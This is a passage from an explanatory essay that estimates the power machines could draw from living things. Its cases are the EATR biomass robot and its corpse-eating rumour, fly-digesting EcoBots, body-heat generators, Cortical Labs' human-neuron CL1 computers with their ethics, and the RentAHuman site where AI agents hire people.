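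The engine uses external combustion, burning its fuel in a furnace outside the cylinders. The furnace can use almost anything that burns, whereas a petrol engine needs a clean liquid or gas because it burns fuel inside the cylinders. Robotic Technology first planned to use a Stirling engine, in which a sealed gas expands and contracts as it heats and cools, but its partner, Cyclone Power Technologies of Florida, supplied a compact steam engine instead. In the first stage of the work, Cyclone connected a small biomass furnace to its steam generator and made enough steam for a six-cylinder, 16-horsepower engine (about 12 kilowatts).

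The companies estimated that the robot could travel 100 miles (160 kilometres) on 150 pounds (68 kilograms) of vegetation, according to Gizmodo's *Remember EATR, the Military Robot That Was Supposed to Eat Humans?* Air-dried wood holds about 15 megajoules per kilogram, so the robot would use roughly 1,000 megajoules, or 6 per kilometre. This looks optimistic for a Humvee, which the overview suggests as a vehicle. A Humvee burns about a litre of diesel every four kilometres, or 9 megajoules per kilometre, and a small steam engine is unlikely to be more efficient than a diesel engine.

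The planned demonstration was much less demanding. The engine only had to charge the battery for the sensors, controls and arm, not drive the vehicle. According to the overview, the equipment could sit on a trailer.

### How the robot came to eat corpses

On 7 July 2009 Cyclone announced that it had finished the first stage. HeraldNet's *Web rumors of flesh eating robot test PR mettle* traces the corpse story to that press release, in which bloggers took the word "biomass" to include bodies on a battlefield. Robotic Technology made a broader claim, that the robot could extract energy from biomass "(and other organically-based energy sources)", but didn't say what those were.

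An early post, Gizmodo's *DARPA Stops Trying Not to Be Terrifying, Funds Chainsaw-Wielding, Flesh-Eating Robot*, claimed that the machine would live off "flesh, both plant and animal", but said the best fuel would probably be foliage. It credited The Register, a British technology site, as its source. Fox News then ran an article dated 14 July and headlined "Upcoming Military Robot Could Feed on Dead Bodies", which Matt, a blogger at Feral Jundi, reposted. The Fox article quoted Robotic Technology's phrase about other organic sources, and listed grass, wood, old furniture and dead bodies as possible fuel.

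When the story reached the science magazine Discover, *New Robot Would Fuel Itself on Grass, Wood, Human Corpses* attributed the speculation to the robot's developers. It said they believed the robot could live for years on furniture, dead animals and human corpses, and it called corpses "the greatest fuel of all". HeraldNet reports that Fox, Fast Company and CNET had published the story without checking with either company.

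DARPA wanted a correction, and on 16 July the two companies issued a press release saying that the robot was "strictly vegetarian". The Register (2009) admitted that one of its own writers had taken "biomass" to include humans. It quoted the companies as saying that the engine ran on plant matter such as twigs, grass clippings and wood chips. The release also said that desecrating the dead is a war crime. Fox updated its article, but the denial was funny enough to bring the robot even more coverage.

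The companies could only describe what they meant to feed the robot, because they had not yet built a system that could choose its food. A few days later, Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* pointed out that they still had to work out how it would tell plants from animals. The project overview requires only that it separate materials such as wood, grass and paper from rocks, metal and glass, and by that test a dead sheep would count as fuel. It was therefore reasonable to ask what the robot might burn by mistake, but nobody had evidence that its makers wanted it to burn corpses.

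Harry Schoell, Cyclone's chief executive, told HeraldNet that using bodies was "not even efficient" and described the human body as essentially a sack of water. His claim can be checked against Cole's estimate that a 66-kilogram man's body contains about 602 megajoules. The body also holds some 40 kilograms of water, which would take about 100 megajoules to heat and boil away. That leaves roughly 7.6 megajoules per kilogram, about half as much as air-dried wood but close to the figure for freshly cut wood. Fresh grass clippings, which the companies recommended as fuel, contain a higher proportion of water than a human body does. By the companies' mileage estimate, one body would power the robot for about 50 miles.

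A better reason to doubt the story is that plants are far more common than corpses almost everywhere the robot would patrol. A robot that burned both would still count as raw-material use.

The project faded after 2010. Cyclone Power Technologies (2010) told shareholders that it had delivered the power system to Robotic Technology in the first quarter of that year, and Finkelstein had planned a demonstration for April. Neither company seems to have announced that the demonstration took place. Cyclone's *Amendment No. 2 to Form 10*, filed with the US financial regulator in 2011, describes agreements with customers but does not include Robotic Technology among them. It also states that no customer had yet tested the engines. In 2015 Gizmodo believed that the plans had been scrapped. According to CapEdge's *Company profile*, Cyclone filed its last quarterly report in 2018 and lost its securities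 registration in 2021.

Robotic Technology Inc.'s web page *Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) Project*, which has a 2025 copyright notice, still lists the robot as a current project and includes the phrase about other organically-based energy sources.

### Robots that digest flies

Researchers at the University of the West of England in Bristol have built small robots that eat insects and use bacteria, rather than fire, to get energy from them. Their first attempt, Slugbot, failed. According to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, the effort might have ended there if a member of the team had not read a paper about microbial fuel cells.

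A microbial fuel cell has two compartments separated by a membrane. In the first, bacteria break down food without oxygen, which releases electrons and hydrogen ions. The bacteria use most of the energy to stay alive, but some electrons reach an electrode and flow through a wire to the second compartment as an electric current. The hydrogen ions cross the membrane and combine with the electrons and oxygen from the air at a second electrode, forming water. Like other fuel cells, a microbial fuel cell is not subject to the Carnot limit on the efficiency of heat engines.

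The first of the robots, EcoBot-I, ran on refined sugar and steered towards light. The University of the West of England's *EcoBot I* reports that the robot covered 80 centimetres in 20 minutes. Its cells gave 5.4 volts with nothing connected and 15 milliamps when short-circuited, but could not deliver both at once. If their voltage fell steadily as the current rose, their maximum power was a quarter of the product of those two figures, or 20 milliwatts. The cells also gradually used up a chemical they needed, which the robot could not have replaced from its surroundings.

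EcoBot-II used air instead of that chemical, and raw food instead of sugar. It weighed 780 grams and carried eight cells filled with bacteria from sewage sludge. *Artificial symbiosis*, by Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, describes experiments in which each cell received one dead fly. In each cycle, the cells charged a bank of capacitors for about 14 minutes, and the robot then moved two to three centimetres in two or three seconds, measured the temperature and sent the reading by radio. It took six hours to cover half a metre. On eight flies, it ran for 11 days on average and travelled two metres.

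The current gives a rough idea of the power. Before adding the flies, the researchers drained each cell through a resistor until the current had fallen to a baseline of 35 microamps. Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2006), in *Energetically autonomous robots*, give the resistance as 2,700 ohms, and power is current squared times resistance:

(35 × 10⁻⁶ A)² × 2,700 Ω ≈ 3.3 millionths of a watt

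Eight cells at that level would supply 26 microwatts (millionths of a watt). The flies raised the current, but even at 100 microamps the robot would have had only about 220 microwatts in total. Each fly weighed 25 milligrams. If a third of that was dry matter containing 20 kilojoules per gram, the eight flies held about 1,300 joules. Running for 11 days at 26 to 220 microwatts, the robot would have turned between 2% and 16% of that energy into electricity.

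These robots also needed people to put in the flies and moisten the electrodes, and EcoBot-II could neither catch food nor get rid of waste. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues later built EcoBot-III to collect food and water, digest the food and expel the waste. It ran on sludge for seven days before a mechanical failure. The Bristol team suggested that such robots might one day patrol sewers, where food is plentiful but solar panels would get no sunlight.

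### Electricity from warm skin

A person's body heat can power a device without harming the wearer. Devices usually collect it with a thermoelectric generator, which has no moving parts and consists of many small pieces of semiconductor between a warm surface and a cool one. Heat makes the mobile charges in each piece drift towards the cool side. In one type of semiconductor these charges are negative electrons, and in the other they behave as positive charges, so the small voltages add up when the two types are joined alternately in a chain. A current flows when a circuit connects the ends of the chain.

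In 2021 Jianliang Xiao's group at the University of Colorado Boulder described a stretchable generator of this kind in *Science Advances*. People can wear it as a ring or bracelet, and it can repair itself after a cut. The group reported about one volt per square centimetre. Many news articles presented this as the energy the device could take from skin, confusing voltage with energy as Morpheus does in *The Matrix*. The group measured that voltage with a temperature difference of 95 degrees across the device. Voltage rises in proportion to the difference, so two degrees would give about 0.02 volts per square centimetre.

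The temperature difference affects power even more than voltage, because the current rises along with the voltage. Halving the difference therefore cuts the power to a quarter. In 2024 Zhi-Gang Chen's group at Queensland University of Technology reported in *Science* that its printed, flexible generator produced more than 3 microwatts per square centimetre at a difference of one degree. At two and a half degrees, it would produce about 19 microwatts per square centimetre.

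In practice, a generator on the skin can't use the whole gap of about 12 degrees between skin and an ordinary room. Most of the temperature drop occurs in the layer of still air outside the generator, which leaves only a few degrees across the generator itself. By the same rule, the whole gap would give over 400 microwatts, but a resting body doesn't supply enough heat for that. An adult gives off 100 watts through about 1.8 square metres of skin, or 5.6 milliwatts per square centimetre, and the Carnot limit for a gap of 12 degrees is 3.9%, so even a perfect engine would get only about 220 microwatts.

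Good thermoelectric materials reach about a sixth of the Carnot limit near room temperature. If half the temperature difference between skin and air fell across the generator, an optimistic assumption for a thin one, it would produce about 20 microwatts per square centimetre. A wide bracelet of 150 square centimetres would supply 3 milliwatts, and a full-body suit 0.36 watts.

### Mining cryptocurrency with visitors

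In the Institute of Human Obsolescence, a Dutch art project, the artist Manuel Beltrán asked visitors to lie still in suits fitted with thermoelectric generators, which turned their body heat into electricity for computers that mined cryptocurrency. Mining computers do large numbers of calculations, competing with one another for new coins. The project mined newer currencies instead of bitcoin because bitcoin already took too much computing to be worth trying.

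The institute reports that 37 people lay there for a total of 212 hours and generated 127.2 watt-hours, about as much as eight or nine phone batteries hold. This is exactly 0.6 watts per person, which suggests that somebody multiplied an assumed rate by the number of hours instead of reading a meter. The rate is higher than the estimate of 0.36 watts for a whole-body suit, though a cold room could account for some of the difference.

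The project was meant to provoke an argument about what people will do for a living once machines do their jobs, and it works well for that. It was a very poor way to run computers, because even at 0.6 watts the suit returned less than 1% of the 97 watts that a visitor's food supplies.

### A sensor, a phone and an AI chip

A typical phone battery holds 15 watt-hours. If it lasts a day, the phone uses about 0.6 watts on average. The Rubin processor, the AI chip from the comparison with human brains, accounts for 2,500 watts of a data centre's power. The table compares both with the power sources in this section, using the generous figure for EcoBot-II, and adds the perfect heat engine from the discussion of *The Matrix*.

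| Source | Power | Needed for one phone | Needed for one Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoBot-II on eight flies | 0.00022 W | 2,700 robots | 11 million robots |
| Thermoelectric bracelet | 0.003 W | 200 bracelets | 830,000 bracelets |
| Whole-body suit, estimated | 0.36 W | 2 people | 7,000 people |
| Suit at the art project's rate | 0.6 W | 1 person | 4,200 people |
| Perfect heat engine | 5.5 W | 1 person for 9 phones | 455 people |

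Body heat can power small sensors that are idle most of the time. A sensor that draws 30 milliwatts for a tenth of a second once a minute uses 50 microwatts on average. A generator of 2.5 square centimetres could supply that, so a patient would not have to change the battery in a heart monitor. EcoBot-II managed its small power supply in the same way, storing energy for 14 minutes and then moving for a few seconds.

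Saving up energy doesn't help much with running an AI system, which does an enormous number of calculations for each answer. A person who wore the whole-body suit all day and night would collect about 31,000 joules, enough to run one Rubin for 12 seconds. The 127.2 watt-hours from the art project would have run it for about three minutes.

Better generators could improve these figures, but not beyond the last row of the table.

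## Computers built with living human neurons

A biological computer is a device in which living neurons on an electrode array receive signals and respond to them. Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, sells one containing human neurons, the CL1, to the public and rents time on other units over the internet. Laboratories grow the neurons from donated cells, so they have never been in anyone's head. The CL1 still uses human cells as hardware, although its users so far are researchers and hobbyists, not machines.

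### From donated cells to working neurons

Technicians start with ordinary cells from blood or skin and add a few genes that turn them back into stem cells, which can keep dividing and become almost any kind of tissue. More genes or chemicals then turn the stem cells into neurons like those of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The technicians spread the young neurons over a chip covered in tiny electrodes, where the cells grow branches and connect with their neighbours.

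Each electrode can detect the slight change in voltage when a nearby neuron fires, and can also send a pulse to make nearby neurons fire. Software turns information into a pattern of pulses, reads the firing that follows, treats it as an action, and sends back more pulses that depend on the action's result.

The best-documented device of this kind is DishBrain, described in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022). Brett Kagan, chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, and his team connected it to a simple version of the arcade game Pong. In the main experiment, they put between 800,000 and a million cells on each chip, over an area of eight square millimetres. Some cells came from the brains of mouse embryos, and the human ones came from two stem-cell lines that other laboratories had made from the foreskins of newborn boys.

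The mouse cells were ready for testing after about 10 days, but the human cells needed about 80. A faster method, which switches on a single gene in the stem cells, produced active neurons in two to three and a half weeks. Throughout this time the cells lived in an incubator at 36°C with controlled oxygen, carbon dioxide and humidity, and had half their liquid replaced every two days. The cultures did not tolerate tests longer than an hour and a half, probably because the wells warmed up and the liquid began to evaporate.

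### How a culture played Pong

In this version of Pong, a ball bounces around a box and a paddle slides up and down one wall to meet it. The chip had about 26,000 electrodes and could record from 1,024 at once, but the team could send separately controlled signals through only eight. The software chose among these according to where the ball was relative to the paddle. It also sent pulses more often as the ball approached, from 4 to 40 a second.

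Every hundredth of a second, the software counted the firing in two other areas of the chip. More firing in one area moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down. Few cultures fire evenly, so the software first adjusted the counts to stop the paddle from drifting to one side, but the software itself did not learn.

When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered the same short, regular burst. When the paddle missed, they delivered pulses at random places and times for four seconds. After a four-second rest, a new ball started in a random direction.

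The idea for this feedback, which includes nothing like a food reward, came from the free energy principle. Karl Friston, a co-author of the paper, developed this theory, which holds that living systems act to make their input more predictable. A culture that misses the ball gets noise, so on this theory it should settle into firing patterns that avoid misses. The paper also mentions a more ordinary possibility, that the regular bursts stabilise whatever connections were just active and the noise disrupts them.

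The main measure was average rally length, the number of hits per miss. The team compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the last fifteen, over 138 sessions with 11 human cultures and 101 sessions with 9 mouse cultures. The three controls were chips that held liquid but no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a simulated paddle that moved at random.

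Only the cultures that could sense the ball improved, and in the last fifteen minutes they beat all three controls. The human cultures started out worse than the empty chips and finished slightly ahead of the mouse cultures.

The size of the effect depends on how one looks at it. For the human cultures, the test of improvement gave a t statistic of 10.44. Dividing by the square root of the number of sessions turns this into a standard effect size:

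10.44 ÷ √138 ≈ 0.9

The average gain was 0.9 times the standard deviation of gains across sessions, which is large by the usual conventions. But the play was poor. The team counted anything over three hits in a row as a "long rally", and even late in the sessions the human cultures produced significantly more of these than the random paddle, but not than the other two controls.

The statistics are also less secure because the 138 sessions came from 11 cultures, and several sessions with one culture are not independent evidence. The experimenters knew which condition they were running. In a pilot study, they found that the equipment sometimes recorded its own pulses as neural firing, which could make a chip appear to play with no cells involved. They fixed this before the main experiment, and the chips without cells then showed no learning.

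A follow-up experiment makes it less likely that the earlier result was a fluke. Over 486 sessions, some cultures received the usual feedback, some received silence in place of both kinds of feedback, and some received information about the ball but no feedback. Only the first group improved significantly over time. But the gains did not last, because the cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session.

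The cells in the Pong experiment changed their firing within minutes in a way that depended on feedback. The NESS (2022), a sceptics' website, objects that Pong was just a metaphor, since the cells received pulses that somebody else decided to call a ball. That is true, but a brain also receives only pulses from the eyes, and the change in firing would be worth knowing about even without a paddle drawn on a screen.

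### The dispute over "sentience"

The paper's title attributed sentience as well as learning to the cultures. The researchers defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, and concluded that their cultures met this definition.

Thirty researchers objected in the same journal. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed et al., 2023) defended scientists' negative reaction as legitimate and challenged the claim that a single layer of neurons had behaved intelligently and sentiently. According to The Ethics Blog, from Uppsala University's bioethics centre, the researchers also accused the DishBrain team of overselling what the work could do for society. Journalists tend to rely on abstracts, and the critics thought that scientists then amplify the same claims in interviews.

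In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023), the DishBrain team replied that it had meant the word "sentience" to be deflationary. It argued that the free energy literature gives everyday words narrow technical meanings. "Surprise", for example, is a quantity in information theory, and a "belief" is a probability distribution. The team noted that the final paper had defined sentience, and that researchers had already counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence. It admitted that the introduction had left out some earlier work that the critics cited, and proposed that papers include glossaries until the field agrees on its terms.

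In a third letter, the neuroethicists Karen Rommelfanger, Khara Ramos and Arleen Salles doubted that a word keeps its technical meaning once it reaches the public. Their argument seems the better one. By the paper's definition, a thermostat that learns its owner's habits might count as sentient. Most readers take "sentient" to mean "able to feel", and the experiment did not measure feeling. A definition in the text can do little to prevent that misreading when millions of people see the title without it.

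Kagan was more careful in the press release, Science in Public's *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, where he spoke of "something that resembles intelligence". The Science Media Centre, which collects experts' reactions for journalists, published one neuroscientist's view that the dishes showed simple circuit responses, which were scientifically useful but unsurprising.

### The CL1 and its data centres

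Cortical Labs announced the CL1 in March 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* gives the machine's price as about $35,000 and describes built-in life support that keeps the neurons alive for up to six months. The machine controls their temperature and gases, supplies nutrients and filters out waste. It has 64 electrodes, far fewer than DishBrain's chip, and users can control 60 of them.

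In March 2026 the company opened a facility in Melbourne with 120 of these units, which customers use over the internet. Its chief executive, Hon Weng Chong, told Information Age, an Australian technology news site, that the company makes its neurons from donated blood and has kept cells alive for 500 days. He described most of the engineering as plumbing, because the neurons need a steady supply of nutrients and their waste has to be removed. Staff have to replace a unit's tubing every five or six months.

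Reports differ on the number of neurons in each unit. Information Age and Tom's Hardware give 200,000, and TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* links larger figures to the DishBrain period. But *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026), which used CL1s through the company's cloud service, also gives about 800,000. The higher figure is probably more accurate for current machines.

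Cortical Labs is developing a second site in Singapore, where it plans to install up to 1,000 units with DayOne, a data centre company that is also providing capital. NUS Medicine (2026), the medical school of the National University of Singapore, showed a prototype rack of 20 units to about 80 guests on 6 August. NUS Medicine staff will oversee the growth of the cells. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports that the rack has 16 million neurons, or 800,000 per unit. The partners call it the first independently operated rack of this kind, a claim about who runs it and not about any outside check of its performance.

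### Playing Doom

The CL1 drew the most attention for a demonstration with *Doom*, a 1993 game in which the player explores a maze and shoots monsters. An ordinary computer runs the game and the neurons' firing helps control the player's character, although some headlines claimed that the neurons could run *Doom*.

Sean Cole, a developer, set this up with the company's team in a few days. Kagan compared the cells to a beginner who has never seen a computer. He said they showed evidence of seeking out enemies, shooting and turning, and that they died a lot in the game. Cortical Labs makes a much bolder claim on its website, where it promises systems that need minimal energy and training data "to master complex tasks".

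*Doom* is a harder game than Pong, but the *Doom* demonstration is weaker evidence of what the neurons contribute. Sixty electrodes can't carry a picture of a room, so software has to reduce the scene to a few signals and turn the neurons' firing into moves. If that software can learn, it may account for some or all of the improvement. Replacing the neurons with random firing and leaving the rest of the system alone would test this, much as the DishBrain team did with its random paddle. Information Age's account contains no scores and no such comparison.

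The classification tests in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies* are more useful because they compare different ways of turning data into pulses for the same type of hardware. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, describes an outside group at the University of California, Santa Cruz that studies how feedback can produce goal-directed behaviour in brain organoids (small balls of neural tissue).

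None of this yet shows that a CL1 does a commercially useful computation better than a chip. Chong says the machines are not meant to replace silicon. He expects them to help where data is scarce, such as in robotics and fraud detection. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) puts the technology years or decades away from challenging mainstream computing.

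### What the power figures cover

According to Futurism, Chong told Bloomberg that each CL1 needs less power than a handheld calculator. He told Information Age that it uses 30 watts, and *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) gives a company figure of about 25 watts. A solar calculator runs on well under a thousandth of a watt, so the calculator comparison and the wattage figures can't refer to the same thing.

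The calculator claim could be true of the cells alone. A human brain uses about 20 watts for 86 billion neurons, and at the same rate 800,000 neurons would need:

20 W × 800,000 ÷ 86 billion ≈ 0.0002 W

But the cells cannot run without life support. The blog Live in the Future says the CL1's 25 to 30 watts include the life-support system, which makes sense because it is inside the box. On that basis, a CL1 uses at least 130,000 times as much power per neuron as a brain. Most of that power goes to pumps, heaters and electronics that a much smaller culture would also need.

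Cortical Labs says a full rack uses 800 to 1,000 watts. At 25 watts each, the 20 units in Singapore would use 500 watts, so the higher figure presumably covers a rack with more units, or shared equipment. Stan points out that the announcement of the Singapore prototype contains no energy figures, although saving energy is its main argument.

The figures for a running machine leave out the work of growing the neurons. If an incubator draws 100 watts, keeping it on for DishBrain's 80 days takes 192 kilowatt-hours. A laboratory that grew 50 cultures in it at once would use about 4 kilowatt-hours on each. If it grew only one, that culture would take more energy to prepare than the 130 kilowatt-hours a CL1 uses in six months at 30 watts. Either way, somebody has to make the nutrient liquid, keep everything sterile and throw away the cultures that fail.

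A culture's limited life adds to these costs. Nobody can copy the connections between neurons that hold what a culture has learned, whereas an engineer can copy a trained program to a million chips in minutes and keep it for decades. DishBrain's cultures also lost most of what they had learned between sessions.

### A cheaper Pong player

A small chip playing Pong is a fairer comparison for the CL1, which uses 30 watts, than an AI processor, which needs thousands of watts when its share of a data centre is included. News reports often compare the CL1 with the AI processor, but this is of little use because the processor does vastly more work. Steve Furber, a computer engineer at the University of Manchester, told New Scientist that it is a very big step from a small network playing a game to a large language model.

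No published test has directly compared the power used by DishBrain and a conventional chip playing the same game, but a rough estimate is enough. DishBrain's game updated 100 times a second. At each update, a program only has to check whether the ball is above or below the paddle and move the paddle accordingly. Allowing a generous 100 instructions per update, the program needs 10,000 instructions a second. A low-power microcontroller, the sort of chip in a remote control, can execute a million a second on less than a milliwatt. The program would miss only when the paddle couldn't move fast enough to reach the ball.

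| What is running | Power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 800,000 neurons, without life support | 0.0002 W | scaled from a human brain |
| Microcontroller that plays Pong | under 0.001 W | estimate |
| One CL1 | 25–30 W | company figures |
| Full rack of CL1s | 800–1,000 W | company figure |

The chip therefore plays far better than any culture has, using less than a twenty-five-thousandth of the power. Its programmer gave it the answer, while the neurons had to find it, but finding it is also a small problem for a program that learns. DishBrain's software had already worked out the ball's position relative to the paddle and reduced it to a choice of eight electrodes, so a learner mainly needs to discover whether each electrode means "up" or "down". A simple trial-and-error program could do that with a table of 16 numbers, which would fit on the same chip.

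Cortical Labs' stronger claim is about learning from few examples. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares DishBrain's cultures on this measure with deep reinforcement learning, in which a large artificial network learns by trial and error. Such networks need a lot of training, so they are easy to beat in a short game. Better performance by the neurons would interest biologists, but it would not be evidence about energy use or show how the neurons compare with a learning algorithm designed for a problem this small.

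The case for using human neurons instead of a chip is much stronger when researchers want to study the neurons themselves, because a chip can't replace them in an experiment on, for example, the effects of alcohol on neurons. The DishBrain team wanted to see how drugs and genetic changes affect living cells as they work.

### FinalSpark and organoid intelligence

FinalSpark, a Swiss company, also rents remote access to living neurons. Its Neuroplatform uses small spheres of human cells instead of the thin layers in DishBrain, so each neuron can connect in every direction, as in a brain. But electrodes on a flat chip touch only the outside of a sphere, and cells in the middle of a large sphere can't get enough oxygen without blood vessels.

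In 2023, Lena Smirnova and colleagues, including some who had worked on DishBrain, proposed a broader research programme called "organoid intelligence". They wanted to grow larger brain organoids, supply them with fluid through fine channels, connect them to sensors and computers, and train them. Medicine was at least as important to the plan as computing, since organoids grown from patients' cells could help researchers study conditions such as dementia. They also called for ethicists to work with the scientists from the start and for the public to be involved.

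### Consent and ownership

A donor may have given blood or skin for medical research without imagining that a company would sell neurons made from those cells as computer parts. Some people would not mind, but others might object to commercial or military use, or to their cells playing a violent game. General consent to research does not show whether a donor would accept these uses. A consent form could name computing as a possible use and explain whether the donor can later withdraw, though withdrawal has little effect once a laboratory has sent copies of the cells to others.

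DishBrain's human cells came from newborn boys, who could not consent, so any permission had to come from adults. The team received the cell lines under material transfer agreements. These are contracts between institutions about who may use a biological material and for what purpose, and donors are not usually parties to them.

Courts have been reluctant to treat people as the owners of cells that have left their bodies. John Moore sued after his doctor developed a valuable cell line from his spleen. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California ruled that Moore had no property right in the cells but could sue the doctor for not telling him about the commercial interest. On that reasoning, someone who donated cells for a neuron computer would have a right to be told about such interests, but no claim to a share of the computer's rental income.

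The cells also carry the donor's DNA for as long as the cell line survives. Even if a company removes the name from the tube, someone might still identify the donor by matching that DNA against a genetic database.

### Could a culture feel anything?

In *Playing Brains*, Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argue that the DishBrain design may risk creating artificial suffering. They draw on the DishBrain team's own theory, which holds that living systems strive to avoid unpredictable input. The experiment trains its cultures by giving them such input at twice the voltage of the normal signals. Milford and colleagues conclude that researchers should proceed cautiously.

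A cautious laboratory could use silence as a gentler alternative to the noise, but in the follow-up experiment, cultures given silence did not improve significantly over time.

Burkett, writing for the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, thinks present neuron cultures are not sentient in any sense that matters morally. He compares DishBrain to a slot machine, which also takes input and gives output. He adds that later versions with real sentience would be a serious moral problem.

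The slot machine is a weak comparison, because neurons support feelings in people, while nobody has a reason to think that a slot machine's parts could ever do so. Searle doubted that running a program could give a chip feelings, but that doubt is no reason to dismiss a culture of neurons. A functionalist would look instead at how the culture is organised, and would find a single layer of cells with no separate brain regions, no nerves for sensing injury and very little memory.

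Today's neuron cultures seem unlikely to suffer because they lack organisation. Their avoidance of noise is weak evidence that they do, since simple programs can also learn to avoid things. But no agreed test exists for detecting feelings in a dish of neurons, and the usual evidence from behaviour and anatomy is harder to apply when the only behaviour is moving a paddle.

In its 2021 guidelines, the International Society for Stem Cell Research exempted most organoid work from specialised ethical review because it saw no biological evidence that brain organoids were conscious or could feel pain. It asked researchers to watch for new issues as the tissue becomes more complex. The society did not specify how complex a culture must be before the exemption should end, and a company that plans to sell larger cultures has an interest in where that limit is set.

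### Cells instead of people

A person whose brain served as hardware would lose time, freedom and perhaps the use of the brain itself, whereas someone who donates blood to grow neurons loses only a little blood. The neurons have none of the donor's memories and no life outside the dish for the work to interrupt. If a future culture of neurons could suffer, it would be a new victim, and the donor would be unaffected.

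A CL1 also has only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a person's brain. Holding all 86 billion would take about 107,500 units. At 30 watts and $35,000 each, they would draw 3.2 megawatts and cost nearly $3.8 billion, and neurons in different units would have no direct connections. A resting person keeps the same number alive and fully connected on about 100 watts. The main reason for the difference is life support, which a body provides very well.

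This might favour using whole people only if the machine wanted a complete brain and could make it do the machine's work. A machine that wanted neurons for their ability to learn could start with one stem-cell line and multiply it indefinitely. It would have no reason to keep a population of donors, so its interest in human cells would not protect anyone. For now, it would still need people to maintain the cells and equipment.

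## RentAHuman and people working for AI agents

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people to do tasks outside a computer, such as fetching a parcel from the post office. It is a real case of machines using people for labour. Agents are programs, usually built on a language model, that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser. They can do almost nothing outside a computer without human help, just as the CL1 relies on staff at Cortical Labs to replace its tubing every few months.

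RentAHuman's founder is Alexander Liteplo, whom The News' *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* describes as a cryptocurrency software engineer. The site was real, though The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, which reported its slogan, "Robots need your body", suggested that it was a joke. Some of the jobs listed were barely serious.

### How an agent hires someone

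People use RentAHuman through ordinary web pages, and software can connect to it in two ways. One is an API, a set of commands that lets one program operate another over the internet. The other is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. An agent using MCP picks from a list of named tools, much as it would choose to run a web search. According to pkgstats' *rentahuman-mcp*, which reproduces the software's instructions, one tool finds people by skill, hourly rate or name, and another fetches a person's full profile.

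The agent can message someone it has found or post an advert, which the site calls a bounty. According to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, the agent then messages applicants, books one and pays by card or in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. The site holds the money in escrow until the requester approves the work. According to RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, requesters should state the task, the place and the proof they want back. For example, an agent that needed to know whether a shop had closed could find someone nearby, send the address, ask for a photograph and release $10 when it arrived.

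No person has to approve any of these steps, but someone still has to install the software and supply the money. During setup, the agent either registers its own account or links to a human operator's.

Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks* mentions adverts for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton at $100 an hour. It also describes an agent that, while helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, adds a request to find a thirsty-looking tree and water it.

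Many of the early jobs needed no physical work. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 adverts publicly visible on 20 February and found that about 92% allowed remote work. By 31 May, the share of physical jobs had probably risen. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) had coders read 779 task adverts, nearly all from RentAHuman, and found that 48.5% required some action in the physical world. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because a job listed as remote can still require physical action, such as photographing a glacier.

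### Half a million sign-ups and few finished jobs

The number of workers grew much faster than the amount of work. In the first week, The News counted more than 81,000 registered people and about 80 agents. In *Job Board for AI Agents Immediately Overrun With Humans Desperate for Work*, Wilkins found people using the site to advertise themselves, including a Swiss architect and someone who offered to do anything. By then the site claimed 377,000 users and over 11,000 bounties. By the time of Mehta and Deshkumar's study, it reported 539,000 registered workers.

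The 11,000 figure is almost certainly not a count of adverts. On 20 February the home page showed a total of 12,049 bounties, but Mehta and Deshkumar could retrieve only 303. Each advert has a set number of places for workers, up to 500 for jobs such as following a social media account, and they found that the places in their 303 adverts added up to exactly 12,049. The home page was apparently counting places, and there were about 45 registered workers for each place.

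Requesters had marked 37 of the 303 adverts as completed, but 35 of those showed no filled places. The paper's text reports 295 filled places, or 2.4% of the total, but a table gives 0.8%. Both percentages are small, and a filled place doesn't prove that anyone did the work or was paid. Some requesters may have found people on the site and hired them privately, which would make the true number of jobs somewhat higher.

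Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, tried to earn money on RentAHuman. Wilkins recounts in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* that Rogers offered himself at $20 an hour, then at $5, and heard nothing either time. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and tweeting about it, and got no reply. An agent did accept him for a $110 job delivering flowers to the AI company Anthropic, but this turned out to be a publicity stunt for a start-up. When Rogers stopped responding, the agent sent ten messages within a day and then wrote to his work email address. His last attempt, putting up Valentine's Day flyers, was also advertising and also came to nothing. Rogers earned no money from the experiment, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

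Other checks from those weeks went the same way as the reporter's. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 job to collect a parcel that had attracted 30 applicants and was still undone after two days. Either Mehta or Deshkumar applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it, sent a screenshot as proof and never heard back, so the requester gained a follower without hiring anyone.

One reason for the shortage of real errands is that couriers, cleaners and takeaways already accept orders online, and an agent with a browser and a payment card can use them as a person would. These businesses also have staff, insurance and a reputation to protect. RentAHuman is useful for jobs that no business offers, and so far few agents seem to have had many of those.

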